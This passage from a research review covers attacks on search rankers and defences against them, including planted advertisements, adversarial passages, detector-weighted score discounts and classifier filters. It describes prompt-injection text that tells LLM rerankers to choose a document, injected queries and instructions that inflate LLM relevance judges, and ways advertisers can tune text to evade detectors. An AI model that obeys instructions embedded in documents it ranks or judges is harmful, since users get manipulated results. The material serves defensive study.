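The monoT5 results are compatible given these differences. When off-topic text was added to the end of a passage, monoT5 scored the edited passage above the original in about 35% of Parry and colleagues' comparisons. In Tamber and Lin's test, the edited passage also had to outrank all the others, and it did so 17% of the time. Both results mean that the ranker usually penalises the added text, but often too little to push the page down to where users won't see it. For a search engine that wants to keep advertisements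 out of its top results, the share in the top five is more informative than the average loss, which is more useful for estimating how much extra penalty a detector needs to supply.

### Newer embedding models and LLM rerankers

Most of the models in these two studies are now old, but newer embedding models still tend to favour early text. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reported that models consistently preferred content at the start of documents, and *PosIR* (2026), a benchmark that records where the relevant text is, found the same in most of the embedding models it covered. The bias grew with document length. NV-Embed-v2 instead favoured late text, so an advertiser targeting that model might do better by putting the advertisement at the start. A defence that checked only the ends of pages would therefore be a poor choice.

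Bigdeli and colleagues tested ranking attacks on two newer systems, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and an LLM reranker called RankLLM. They added sentences, each written for a particular query, to passages that an older reranker, MiniLM, had ranked between 51st and 100th. On MS MARCO queries, 43% of the edited passages reached the top ten in two older BERT-style rerankers, compared with 28% in Qwen3-Embedding and 19% in RankLLM. On the 2019 TREC queries, 54% reached the top ten in Qwen3-Embedding and 41% in RankLLM.

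These numbers may overstate how much harder the newer systems were to fool, because Bigdeli and colleagues trained their sentence writer on feedback from MiniLM, which resembles the older rerankers more than it does an LLM. An attacker with feedback from the LLM reranker might do better. Text written to match the query again worked better when placed early. In the easier half of their training data, 73% of passages with the inserted sentence at the start reached MiniLM's top ten, compared with 22% when it came after the fourth sentence or later.

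LLM rerankers also have a weakness that older rankers mostly lack, because they follow instructions. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, added text that told the model to choose the document or to change its criteria for relevance. The reranker compared four documents at a time, and every irrelevant document among the 100 candidates carried the instruction. This is a worst case, since real attackers would rarely control so many results. These are some of the nDCG@10 scores on the 2019 TREC queries when the text told the model to choose the document:

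| Reranker | No attack | Instruction at the start | Instruction at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.673 | 0.463 | 0.283 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.720 | 0.269 | 0.090 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.716 | 0.401 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.729 | 0.297 | 0.074 |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 0.695 | 0.699 | 0.691 |

BM25 alone scored 0.506, so most of these rerankers, when attacked, gave far worse results than no reranking. Instructions placed at the end usually did more damage, though not for every model and type of instruction. Larger models mostly lost more. Averaged over both types of instruction and both positions, the loss was about 40% of the clean score for Gemma-3-4B and 76% for Gemma-3-27B. Gemma-3-1B lost nothing, but its clean score was only 0.233, so it had little ranking quality to lose.

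Flan-T5 is a more interesting exception because it ranked well and its rankings barely changed under attack. Yin and colleagues suggest that its separate encoder, which reads the whole input in both directions, makes it less likely to give undue weight to an instruction late in the input. The encoder would not necessarily protect it from advertisements. monoT5 has the same basic architecture, and passages fell less than two places in its rankings when tailored promotion was added at the end.

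Tamber and colleagues ran the closest recent equivalent of the random-sentence test, adding MS MARCO and Wikipedia sentences to relevant passages. They recorded whether a passage's score rose, but not how many places it fell. Neither Bigdeli and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues put an ordinary advertisement into a relevant page, so their results don't show how many places an advertisement would lower a page in a large LLM reranker's ranking.

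### Newer LLM judges

Some judges are less resistant to added queries than the two that Tamber and Lin tested. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) added one sentence to the start of passages that both the human assessors and the judge itself had marked irrelevant. When that sentence was the query, Gemma-3-4B gave most of the passages the top grade, while Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B were relatively robust. A sentence that only listed the query's words had little effect on Qwen, but it raised Gemma's grades about as much as a sentence that answered the query.

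*The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (Vo, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested two larger models and added the query in eight languages. Measured against human grades, the false-positive rate of GPT-OSS-20B rose from 22% to 27% with the English query and to 31% with the Vietnamese one. For Qwen3-32B, the English query raised it from 26% to 38%. Instructions in English raised the rates much more, to 69% and 54%. A Russian instruction raised Qwen3-32B's rate to 62%, so a filter that looks for English phrases would miss many of these attacks.

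These judges produce false positives even without an attack, so engineers who use one to evaluate a defence will mistake some of the judge's errors for failures of the defence. The judge's confidence is little help in finding those errors. When Yu and colleagues asked their four judges for a yes or no on unaltered passages, average confidence was above 95% for both wrong and right answers.

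## Lowering a document's score by a detector's confidence

Neural rankers penalise added advertisements too little, so Parry and colleagues use a second model to add to the penalty. This model estimates the probability that a document contains promotion, and the search engine combines that estimate with the relevance score. The higher the estimated probability, the more the document's score falls, whereas a filter either removes a document or leaves its score unchanged.

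### The detector

No labelled collection of advertisements planted in web passages existed, so Parry and colleagues had to train the detector on other data. They decided against using sentences from the language models that wrote their test advertisements, because each model writes differently and there are too many open models for a search engine to have a check for each one.

Parry and colleagues trained their detector on the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, from a shared task at the SemEval-2020 workshop. The corpus has about 15,000 spans of text from news articles, labelled with 18 classes, 17 of which denote a kind of propaganda. They considered it a useful parallel to promotion because it includes "weasel words", phrases that subtly promote or discredit someone. They merged the 17 propaganda classes into one, balanced it against the remaining class, and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model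 closely related to BERT, to separate the two. The probability that RoBERTa gives to the propaganda class is used as the probability of promotion. The training data contained none of the advertisements that the detector was later used to find.

The detector can read a whole passage at once, or it can read through a sliding window, a short stretch of text that moves along the passage. Parry and colleagues prefer windows because of attention bleed-through, since neutral text around an advertisement might make it look less promotional. They compared the two methods on test sets in which half the passages carried promotion. The recall, or share of promotional passages caught, was:

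| Inserted sentence and position | Whole passage | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, before the passage | 0.156 | 1.000 |
| Fixed, after | 0.120 | 0.935 |
| Llama 2, before | 0.256 | 0.458 |
| Llama 2, after | 0.182 | 0.430 |
| GPT-3.5, before | 0.294 | 0.509 |
| GPT-3.5, after | 0.230 | 0.496 |

Windows helped in every case, but they also produced more false alarms. Parry and colleagues report precision and recall, from which the false-positive rate on a balanced test set follows:

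false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For GPT-3.5 sentences placed just after the most relevant sentence, the window detector had a precision of 0.860 and a recall of 0.491, so it flagged 8.0% of clean passages. The whole-passage detector had a precision of 0.847 and a recall of 0.230, so it flagged 4.2%. The results for the other kinds of sentence give the same two rates. Using windows therefore roughly doubled both the share of GPT-3.5 advertisements caught and the share of clean passages wrongly flagged.

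The near-perfect recall for fixed sentences mostly shows that RoBERTa can recognise the five sentences used, one for each advertised subject. A window that contains little besides one of these sentences will get much the same estimate in every passage. The detector missed about half of the tailored sentences, which were different in every passage.

### The combined score

Once the detector has an estimate for each document, the final score is a weighted average:

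S(q, d) = α × ranker score(q, d) + (1 − α) × S′(d)

S′(d) is 1 minus the probability of promotion, and α is the mixing weight, the ranker's share of the final score. Dividing by α and dropping the part that is the same for every document gives a simpler expression that produces the same order:

ranker score(q, d) − λ × P(promotion in d), where λ = (1 − α) / α

λ is the most that a document can lose, measured in the ranker's own units. It is 0.11 when α is 0.9, 0.67 when α is 0.6 and 9 when α is 0.1. If a page leads another by more than λ, the discount cannot reverse their order, whatever the detector's estimates. This protects a strong clean page from the detector's mistakes, but it also protects a strong page that carries an advertisement.

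The ranker needs no retraining, because the formula uses only its output. A search engine operator could therefore apply the discount to a licensed ranker it cannot modify. The operator could also replace the detector without changing the ranker, but would then have to rescan the collection.

Because S′(d) doesn't depend on the query, the engine can compute it at indexing time and store one number per document. For the 8.84 million MS MARCO passages, at four bytes each, this takes about 35 megabytes. At query time, the engine does one small extra calculation per candidate.

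If a dense retriever scores by dot product, the engine can build the discount into the index. It appends S′(d) to each passage vector, multiplies the query vector by α, and then appends 1 − α to the query vector. The dot product of the two extended vectors equals the combined score, so the discount applies to the whole collection and can keep a page off the shortlist.

The disadvantage of a precomputed penalty is that it is the same for every query. Someone who wants to buy a motorcycle may be looking for the kind of page that the detector penalises. When the detector wrongly flags a clean page, that page loses score in every search.

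### Maximum or minimum over the windows

When a document has several windows, the engine has to reduce the detector's estimates for them to one number. Suppose three pages compete for a query. Page A is a good answer with an advertisement at the end. Page B is a good answer with no promotion, but the detector mistakes one of its paragraphs for promotion because it urges readers to act. Page C contains no promotion but is less relevant.

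| Page | Ranker score | P(promotion) in each window | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.93 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

If the engine uses the most suspicious window, S′ is the minimum of 1 − P, which is 0.10 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.90 for C. The combined scores are then:

| α | A | B | C | Order |
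|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 0.960 | 0.930 | 0.800 | A B C |
| 0.9 | 0.874 | 0.877 | 0.810 | B A C |
| 0.8 | 0.788 | 0.824 | 0.820 | B C A |
| 0.6 | 0.616 | 0.718 | 0.840 | C B A |

The advertisement ranks last and the better clean page first only if α is between about 0.79 and 0.83. The advertisement stays ahead of C if α is larger, and the false alarm pushes B behind a less relevant page if α is smaller.

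However, the formula that Parry and colleagues print takes the maximum of 1 − P, which comes from the least suspicious window, so one clean paragraph is enough to hide the advertisement. With this formula, S′ is 0.95 for A, 0.90 for B and 0.95 for C. At α = 0.6 the scores are 0.956, 0.918 and 0.860, so A stays first, as it would at any other α above zero.

The maximum appears in both the first preprint by Parry and colleagues and the published paper, but it is hard to reconcile with their results. The window detector caught every passage that began with a fixed sentence. Under the printed rule, a passage counts as promotional only if all its windows do, and the last window of such a passage normally contains only original text. To catch every passage, the detector would have had to flag the original text in all of them, yet it flagged only 8% of clean passages. The only exception would be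 a window as long as the passage, but detection on whole passages caught just 16% of these advertisements.

The ranking results also suggest that Parry and colleagues probably used the minimum and misprinted the formula. Under the printed rule, an edited copy would get nearly the same S′ as its original because it still contains most of the same clean windows, so the discount could hardly have separated the two. They do not state how long the windows are or whether they rescaled the rankers' scores before mixing. Anyone who reimplements the defence should check their released scripts for both details and for the formula.

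Other proposed defences have had similar problems. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), a paper about defences against poisoned passages, reproduces peer reviews of a system that combined several risk signals. One criticism was that the threshold became less restrictive as documents became riskier. Another was that one term in the score had the wrong sign, or at least a confusing one, which made it unclear whether a high score meant danger or safety. Working through two or three invented documents by hand would expose either mistake.

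Using the minimum produces more false alarms on long pages, because each extra window is another chance for one. An average MS MARCO web page is about 19 times as long as an average passage. If every passage-length stretch had an independent 8% chance of a false alarm, about 80% of clean pages would contain at least one. False alarms on the same page are probably correlated, which would make the true figure lower, but the detector would still need recalibrating before a search engine used it on full pages.

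### What the discount did to rankings

For each of the 43 TREC 2019 queries, Parry and colleagues ranked one list of 200 passages, BM25's top 100 and an edited copy of each. For GPT-3.5 sentences, the scores without and with the discount, averaged over the five advertised subjects, were:

| Ranker and position | Best α | nDCG@10 | MRR | MRPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, before | 0.1 | 0.346 → 0.414 | 0.605 → 0.619 | 0.257 → 0.121 |
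| BM25, after | 0.1 | 0.346 → 0.404 | 0.605 → 0.616 | 0.257 → 0.139 |
| ColBERT, before | 0.3 | 0.619 → 0.648 | 0.858 → 0.862 | 0.182 → 0.119 |
| ColBERT, after | 0.1 | 0.510 → 0.607 | 0.837 → 0.813 | 0.334 → 0.126 |
| monoT5, before | 0.9 | 0.615 → 0.634 | 0.869 → 0.838 | 0.215 → 0.143 |
| monoT5, after | 0.6 | 0.506 → 0.606 | 0.815 → 0.780 | 0.406 → 0.134 |
| Contriever, before | 0.2 | 0.535 → 0.589 | 0.724 → 0.783 | 0.298 → 0.151 |
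| Contriever, after | 0.4 | 0.471 → 0.567 | 0.716 → 0.760 | 0.381 → 0.139 |

The discount moved promotional results down in every ranker. For monoT5 with the advertisement at the end, MRPR fell from 0.406 to 0.134. If the first promotional result had the same rank for every query, it would have dropped from between second and third place to between seventh and eighth. Many advertisements would still be on the first page of results.

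The discount also reduced what advertisers gained by placing the sentence at the end. Without the discount, monoT5's nDCG@10 was 0.109 lower when the advertisement came last than when it came first, and the discount cut this gap to 0.028. It recovered the most nDCG@10 where monoT5's own penalty for the advertisement was weakest.

On these figures, going back to BM25 would lower ranking quality, although BM25 penalises added text more heavily than the neural models do. Even in its worst case, monoT5 without any defence had an nDCG@10 of 0.506, well above BM25's 0.414 with the discount.

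Parry and colleagues note that the defended scores are still about 0.05 below those that researchers usually report for these models. They attribute part of the shortfall to edited copies of highly relevant passages, some of which keep a high rank. A heavier penalty would push these copies further down, but Parry and colleagues expect it would also reduce precision.

The weakest result is monoT5's MRR, which fell at all five insertion positions, by 0.031 to 0.062. Parry and colleagues point out that none of these drops was statistically significant. They expected little change in MRR because an advertisement usually lowers a page's rank by only a place or two.

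A fall in MRR, however, shows that the detector pushed clean, relevant passages below others. Edited copies count as irrelevant in this test, so moving them down can only raise MRR or leave it unchanged. The largest fall is equivalent to the first relevant result slipping from first to second place for about five of the 43 queries. The actual damage may be greater, because any gains from moving the copies down would hide part of it in the MRR figure.

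The loss probably has to do with how monoT5 scores relevant passages. Parry and colleagues describe its scores as bimodal, with most close to "true" or "false" and relevant passages bunched together at the top. With α at 0.6, a difference of 0.02 in the detector's probability outweighs a difference of 0.01 in relevance. Two clean passages with promotion probabilities of 0.05 and 0.08 might therefore swap places, even though the difference is meaningless and no filter would act on it.

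An appendix by Parry and colleagues extends the test to fixed sentences and to Llama 2. Parts of its table are unreliable. It lists one of monoT5's gains in nDCG@10 as 0.19 where the main results have 0.019, and its rows for text inserted next to the most relevant sentence repeat those for text at the start and end. But it marks two of monoT5's MRR losses as significant: 0.072 for Llama 2 sentences in the middle of the passage and 0.075 for fixed ones. With fixed sentences at the start, the discount left monoT5's nDCG@10 unchanged and lowered its MRR by 0.031. The discount had little lost effectiveness to recover there because monoT5 already penalises those sentences heavily.

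Not every neural ranker lost MRR. Contriever and TAS-B, both dense retrievers, gained MRR at every position. Parry and colleagues report the TAS-B results in their appendix.

### Choosing the mixing weight

The best α ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on the ranker. ColBERT and the dense retrievers did better with a heavy penalty. monoT5 did best at 0.6 when the advertisement came at the end. BM25's rankings recovered from tailored text only when α was small. Its best value was 0.1 wherever the advertisement appeared, and because this was the smallest value in the results, a smaller one might have done better.

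These values don't show how much each ranker depends on the detector, because the rankers' scores are on different scales. BM25 and ColBERT add up contributions from each part of the query, so their scores can spread over many points, whereas monoT5's probabilities lie between 0 and 1. With an α of 0.1, the detector can subtract up to 9 points. That may be a moderate penalty for a BM25 score, but it would be larger than any difference between two monoT5 probabilities. The best values in the table are roughly what one would expect if Parry and colleagues mixed the raw scores without rescaling them.

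The operator therefore has to choose α again after changing the ranker. Rescaling each query's scores to the range 0 to 1 would make α look comparable across rankers, but the penalty's effect would then depend on how the query's scores were distributed. If all the candidates had nearly equal scores, rescaling would stretch the small gaps between them, and the same penalty would count for less than it should. If one page scored far above many poor ones, rescaling would squeeze the poor pages together, and the detector's penalty would determine their order.

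Parry and colleagues chose each α to maximise nDCG@10 on the attacked collection and describe no separate queries for tuning, so their results are for the α that proved best in hindsight. They did not test these settings on a clean collection, so it is unknown how much the settings harm rankings for ordinary queries.

A heavy penalty helped on this collection because half the passages carried promotion, and the detector correctly flagged about six promotional passages for every clean one it flagged. On a clean collection every flag is a mistake, so the best setting is presumably close to α = 1, which turns the discount off. The right setting for a real engine is somewhere in between. Its operators could reasonably decide how much nDCG@10 they are willing to lose on clean queries, then use the heaviest penalty that stays within that limit.

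*ProGRank* (2026) also builds a defended score on top of a dense retriever's own score, but uses gradients from the retriever or a stand-in model where Parry and colleagues use a text classifier. It separately measures how many poisoned passages reach the top results and how well the system performs on clean tasks.

### How much false positives matter

Parry and colleagues' argument that high precision makes false positives nearly harmless depends on how common promotion is. With the window detector's recall of 49.1% and false-positive rate of 8.0%, a collection of 10,000 passages gives:

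| Share carrying promotion | Promotional passages flagged | Clean passages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the test set) | 2,455 | 400 | 86% |
| 10% | 491 | 720 | 41% |
| 1% | 49 | 792 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 799 | 0.6% |

If 1% of passages contain promotion, the detector flags 16 clean passages for every promotional one. For at least half of its flags to be correct, it would have to flag at most about 0.5% of clean passages, a sixteenth of the current rate.

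On a results page with ten clean passages, the detector would wrongly flag 0.8 on average. If its mistakes were independent, 57% of such pages would contain at least one. Nobody has measured the share of promotional passages in this setting, and 1% may be too low for the results that users see, because advertisers prefer pages that rank well. The share could be far higher on commercial topics.

The discount is milder than these counts suggest because it depends on the detector's probability. A clean page just over the flagging threshold loses less than one that looks blatantly promotional, and a page with a large lead over its rivals keeps its place either way. The loss in ranking quality could therefore be small, though the fall in monoT5's MRR suggests that it is not always negligible.

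The detector's probabilities are probably too high for ordinary use, because Parry and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of propaganda and other spans. If its estimates were accurate for a balanced collection, Bayes' rule could correct them for a collection with a different share of promotion. When 1% of passages carry promotion, the correction divides the odds by 99. An estimate of 0.60 then becomes 0.015, 0.90 becomes 0.083, and 0.99 becomes 0.50.

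In the example with three pages, the corrected estimates change the order at α = 0.6 from C B A to B A C. A false alarm no longer pushes down the clean page B, but the advertisement in A now lowers that page by only one place. The correction depends on the detector being well calibrated, which is doubtful for a model trained on news propaganda and applied to web passages.

The training data also affects which clean pages lose rank. A propaganda detector responds to features such as loaded language and exaggeration, so it could flag a charity's appeal, an opinion column or a page that quotes a slogan to rebut it, yet might miss an advertisement that gives only a product's name and price. Parry and colleagues don't break the errors down by type of page. A search engine's operators would need that breakdown if they adopted the discount, since the same publishers would lose rank in search after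 search.

### Related scores and ways around the detector

No one seems to have published a replication of the discount or an attack designed against it. The closest evidence comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers questions using retrieved passages.

*TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a layered defence for RAG, one layer of which also re-ranks documents by a weighted score. The score combines the document's provenance (where it came from), its consistency with the other retrieved documents and the retriever's relevance score, and the system drops any document that scores below 0.35. Parry and colleagues chose their weights by experiment, whereas *TriShieldRAG* bases its weights on how the attack works. Relevance gets the smallest weight because the attacker has optimised the document for it, and provenance gets the largest.

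The weights ensure that a clean document with a correct source label is never dropped at this stage, however poorly it scores on the other two signals. The confidence discount does not protect trusted publishers in this way, but capping the penalty for documents from known sources could add that protection.

A cap of that kind would be risky against promotional insertions, however, because the advertiser may use a reputable site. The fixed sentences, for example, come from rejected Wikipedia edits. The argument for giving relevance little weight is also weaker here, since the rest of the page is relevant without manipulation. The consistency signal depends on which other documents the engine has retrieved, so the engine can't compute it in advance as it can S′(d).

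The detector may not work well on new kinds of promotion. Tamber and Lin found that classifiers trained to detect inserted text performed inconsistently on unfamiliar topics and writing styles, even when the text was potentially hateful and should have been easy to spot. They suggest broader training data and perhaps several lines of defence. Parry and colleagues tested their detector under a change of domain, but on tailored sentences from only two language models, both given the same prompt.

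*Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) tests detectors more broadly, on advertisements that a language model blends into its own answers. It changes the model that writes the advertisements, the advertising style, or both, to simulate advertisers who switch style to evade detection. Similar tests on advertisements in web pages would show whether the 49% recall holds when the advertisements no longer resemble GPT-3.5's writing.

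An advertiser can also use a detector to improve the advertisement. *TeamCMU at Touché* (2025), another study of advertisements in generated answers, trained a classifier to find them and used its output to guide the model that wrote them. The study tested fine-tuning and best-of-N sampling, which generates several versions and keeps the one that the classifier rates best. Both methods made the advertisements significantly harder to detect.

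The discount looks vulnerable to the same approach. About half of the tailored sentences escape the detector on the first attempt. If each attempt had an independent 51% chance of escaping, at least one of three attempts would escape 88% of the time, and at least one of five 97% of the time. These figures are probably too high, because some products are hard to mention naturally on some pages, so real attempts are not independent. But the discount is proportional to the detector's probability, so an advertiser gains from any reduction in that probability, even if the sentence is still flagged.

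To choose between versions, the advertiser needs a detector that makes similar judgements to the engine's. Keeping the engine's model secret would not help much if it followed the published design, since RoBERTa and the propaganda corpus are public and anyone can train a close copy. The engine could instead train on private data, or retrain regularly on advertisements it missed. *TeamCMU at Touché* proposes a version of this retraining in which the ad writer and the classifier improve against each other. Each new detector would change S′ for documents already in the index, so the engine would have to scan the collection again and choose a new α.

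## Tests of classifiers and filters that remove suspect passages

A filter removes every page whose estimated probability of manipulation reaches a threshold set by the search engine, whereas a confidence discount only lowers a suspect page's score. The remaining pages keep their relevance scores, so a filter avoids the small swaps in rank between clean pages that a discount can cause. But each false positive removes a clean page from the results, however relevant it is.

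In the earlier example with three pages, the detector's highest estimates were 0.90 for the good answer with an advertisement, 0.60 for the good clean answer and 0.10 for the less relevant page. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter discards both good answers, leaving only the less relevant page. With a threshold of 0.7, it keeps the clean answer but still discards the page with the advertisement, including whatever was useful on it.

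### What the detectors look for

*Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) reported the first systematic test of such filters on neural rankers. It compared four kinds of detector, three of which need no examples of attacks.

A spamicity detector looks for keyword stuffing. The tests used OSD (Online Spam Detection), a detector from 2008 that gives each document a score from 0 to 1, based mainly on how often words occur in it and how rare they are elsewhere.

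A perplexity filter looks for text that a language model finds hard to predict. Bigdeli and colleagues, who use the measure to test their EMPRA attack, define it as

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

where N is the number of words and P is the probability that the model, here GPT-2, gives to each word after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 45 means that the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 45 equally likely words. The filter discards documents above a limit, on the assumption that attacks leave awkward wording behind.

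The formula averages over the whole document, so clean text can hide a clumsy addition. If an attacker adds 12 words with a perplexity of 200 to a 58-word passage with a perplexity of 35, the combined perplexity is about 47, assuming that neither part changes how predictable the other is. That is within the range of averages, 35 to 51, that Bigdeli and colleagues measured for different sets of unaltered MS MARCO passages.

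A linguistic acceptability filter discards documents that score low for grammar. The scores come from a version of RoBERTa trained on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, a collection of sentences that linguists have marked as acceptable or unacceptable English.

The fourth kind is a supervised classifier. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on pairs of original and attacked passages. Some versions take only the document as input, while others also take the query.

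### The first benchmark

Chen and colleagues attacked MS MARCO passages with three methods. PRADA substitutes synonyms, PAT adds a few trigger words at the start, and IDEM inserts a generated sentence that connects the passage to the query. The team chose passages that the MiniLM reranker had placed between 51st and 1,000th, and kept only the altered versions that rose in the ranking. This gave about 144,000 attacked passages for training and 10,000 for testing.

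In the pointwise task, the detector judges one passage at a time, and half the passages are attacked, so guessing would be 50% accurate. With thresholds tuned on all three attacks, accuracy was 59% for spamicity, 61% for perplexity and 73% for acceptability. Each was weaker against some attacks than others. Perplexity reached 75% on PRADA's substitutions but only 51% on IDEM's fluent sentences. Spamicity did no better than chance on PRADA but reached 70% on IDEM, probably because IDEM's sentences repeat words from the query.

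The supervised classifiers did far better, with 98.0% for RoBERTa without the query and 99.4% with it, but only when they had seen all three attacks in training. The share of attacked passages that RoBERTa caught without the query was:

| Trained on | PRADA | PAT | IDEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA only | 99.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| PAT only | 11.6% | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| IDEM only | 2.2% | 11.7% | 96.1% |
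| All three | 99.6% | 99.9% | 93.6% |

A classifier trained on one attack treated nearly all passages from the others as clean, apparently because it had learned the marks of that attack and not of manipulation in general. The acceptability filter transferred better. With its threshold tuned only on PRADA, it was right 73% of the time across all three attacks, while no classifier trained only on PRADA exceeded 70%. However, the filter also flagged 22% of clean passages.

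The listwise task is closer to real search. The detector examines BM25's top 1,000 passages for a query, of which at most three are attacked, and MiniLM ranks whatever the detector leaves. MRR@10 was 0.392 before the attack and 0.360 after it. The table gives the results with each filter, using the thresholds from the pointwise task:

| Filter | Clean passages removed | Attacked passages removed | Relevant passages lost per query | MRR@10 |
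|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spamicity | 30.3% | 46.9% | 0.74 | 0.122 |
| Perplexity | 26.2% | 49.3% | 0.31 | 0.273 |
| Acceptability | 26.4% | 72.4% | 0.26 | 0.304 |
| BERT, document only | 4.3% | 94.2% | 0.05 | 0.379 |
| BERT, with query | 2.0% | 95.7% | 0.29 | 0.280 |
| RoBERTa, document only | 1.6% | 97.7% | 0.02 | 0.384 |
| RoBERTa, with query | 0.8% | 99.2% | 0.13 | 0.345 |

The three untrained filters, which score perplexity, acceptability and spamicity, did more damage than the attack and were best left off. When Chen and colleagues retuned the thresholds for the best MRR, the filters removed almost nothing. The perplexity filter caught 1.2% of attacked passages, the acceptability filter 0.1% and the spamicity filter none.

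A classifier with a lower false-positive rate can still lose more relevant passages. The version of RoBERTa that took the query as input removed half as many clean passages as the version that did not, but it lost more than six times as many relevant ones. Chen and colleagues explain that attacked passages imitate relevance, so a classifier that can compare them with the query learns to treat relevance as a sign of attack. It then wrongly removes the passages that users most need. Spamicity has a similar problem, probably because a relevant passage tends to repeat the query's words.

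The document-only classifiers were the only filters that helped. With a stricter threshold of 0.99, they recovered about 80% of the MRR@10 lost to the attack. This figure is probably somewhat too favourable. At the original threshold, RoBERTa discarded about 16 clean passages per query and fewer than three attacked ones. Some of the clean passages had ranked above the labelled relevant passage, so removing them raised MRR. Since most MS MARCO queries have only one labelled passage, some of the discarded passages may also have been good answers.

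Chen and colleagues also don't report how the filters affect unattacked lists, and they trained every classifier used in the listwise task on all three attacks. The pointwise results suggest that a classifier facing a new attack would miss most of the attacked passages and still discard clean ones.

### A general detector and a specialised one

Tamber and Lin tested how much a small change in training data matters by training two classifiers based on ModernBERT, a newer version of BERT. Both were trained on passages with inserted queries and keywords, and on relevant passages with one to three inserted sentences. The only difference was that one classifier's inserted sentences were ordinary ones from MS MARCO, while the other's were hateful ones from ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements about minority groups.

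They then tested both on MS MARCO and on five collections that neither had seen in training, which cover climate claims, a finance forum (FiQA), nutrition, scientific claims and COVID-19 research. All figures are percentages:

| Collection | General: clean flagged | General: ordinary missed | General: hateful missed | Specialised: clean flagged | Specialised: ordinary missed | Specialised: hateful missed |
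|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, 2019 queries | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 26.3 | 0.5 |
| MS MARCO, 2020 queries | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 24.8 | 1.6 |
| Climate-FEVER | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 18.2 | 0.5 |
| FiQA | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 0.4 |
| NFCorpus | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 13.7 | 0.9 |
| SciFact | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 |
| TREC-COVID | 1.4 | 8.9 | 12.7 | 1.2 | 23.7 | 5.3 |

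Tamber and Lin describe this as a trade-off between specialisation and generality, but the specialised classifier lost much more than it gained. Averaged over the seven rows, it missed 1.4% of hateful sentences and 19% of ordinary ones, while the general classifier missed 2.7% and 2%. Most of the specialised classifier's advantage on hateful sentences came from the COVID-19 collection. It might be preferable there if hateful insertions are the main concern, but elsewhere it gains very little.

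The specialised classifier also missed more inserted queries, including 10.2% in Climate-FEVER and 11.6% in SciFact. Queries in these two collections are claims written as full statements. The classifier probably treats an inserted claim as an ordinary sentence, which it had not learned to flag.

The classifier whose training data included hateful sentences did worst on clean text in FiQA, where it flagged 12.6% of passages. Tamber and Lin suspect that the forum's coarse language resembled those sentences. A filter with this error rate would delete about 7,300 of the forum's 57,638 posts. The general classifier flagged only 1.2% of MS MARCO, but that is still about 106,000 of its 8.84 million passages. Parry and colleagues' propaganda-trained detector flagged a much larger share of clean passages, but discounting their scores instead of deleting them would have left them all in the index.

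These classifiers nevertheless look better than the summary in *Illusions of Relevance* suggests. On most collections, the general classifier missed about 1% of inserted sentences. But Tamber and Lin made the test easier by inserting sentences without adapting them to the passage, and they acknowledge that a real attacker might blend the text in more carefully. They also did not remove the flagged passages and rank the rest, so the effect on search quality is unknown.

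They also tried to make GPT-4o a stricter relevance judge by adding two rules to its prompt. One tells it to give grade 0 to a passage with irrelevant harmful content. The other forbids grade 3 for a passage that includes completely unrelated content. On the 2019 TREC queries, the results changed as follows:

| | Default prompt | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence added: grade 3 | 42.5% | 9.8% |
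| Ordinary sentence added: grade 2 or 3 | 96.6% | 89.5% |
| Hateful sentence added: grade 3 | 24.0% | 0.9% |
| Hateful sentence added: grade 2 or 3 | 76.9% | 16.9% |
| Average error against human grades | 0.563 | 0.637 |

With the stricter prompt, the judge mostly followed the grading rules. It usually lowered passages with ordinary insertions to grade 2, which may be the right grade for them, and most passages with hateful insertions to below that. But its grades for unaltered passages agreed less with those of human assessors. The average error rose by 13% on the 2019 queries and by 22% on the 2020 ones, and Tamber and Lin leave the cause to further study. If this judge were used to measure a defence, insertions would fool it less often, but its grades would be less accurate overall.

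### How later attacks fared against the filters

More recent attacks add fluent text, which perplexity and acceptability filters handle badly. In their EMPRA experiments, Bigdeli and colleagues measured both for several attacks, including Brittle-BERT, which adds a string of meaningless trigger words, and a simple rewrite by GPT-4. The last column gives the share of passages that rose from between 51st and 100th place into the top ten:

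| Text | Perplexity | Flagged as unacceptable | Reached the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 35.1 | 22% | – |
| GPT-4 rewrite | 53.4 | 16% | 65.0% |
| EMPRA | 35.3 | 28% | 95.6% |
| IDEM | 39.3 | 28% | 87.4% |
| PAT | 50.0 | 53% | 30.6% |
| Brittle-BERT | 115.0 | 94% | 81.3% |
| PRADA | 126.2 | 69% | 3.5% |

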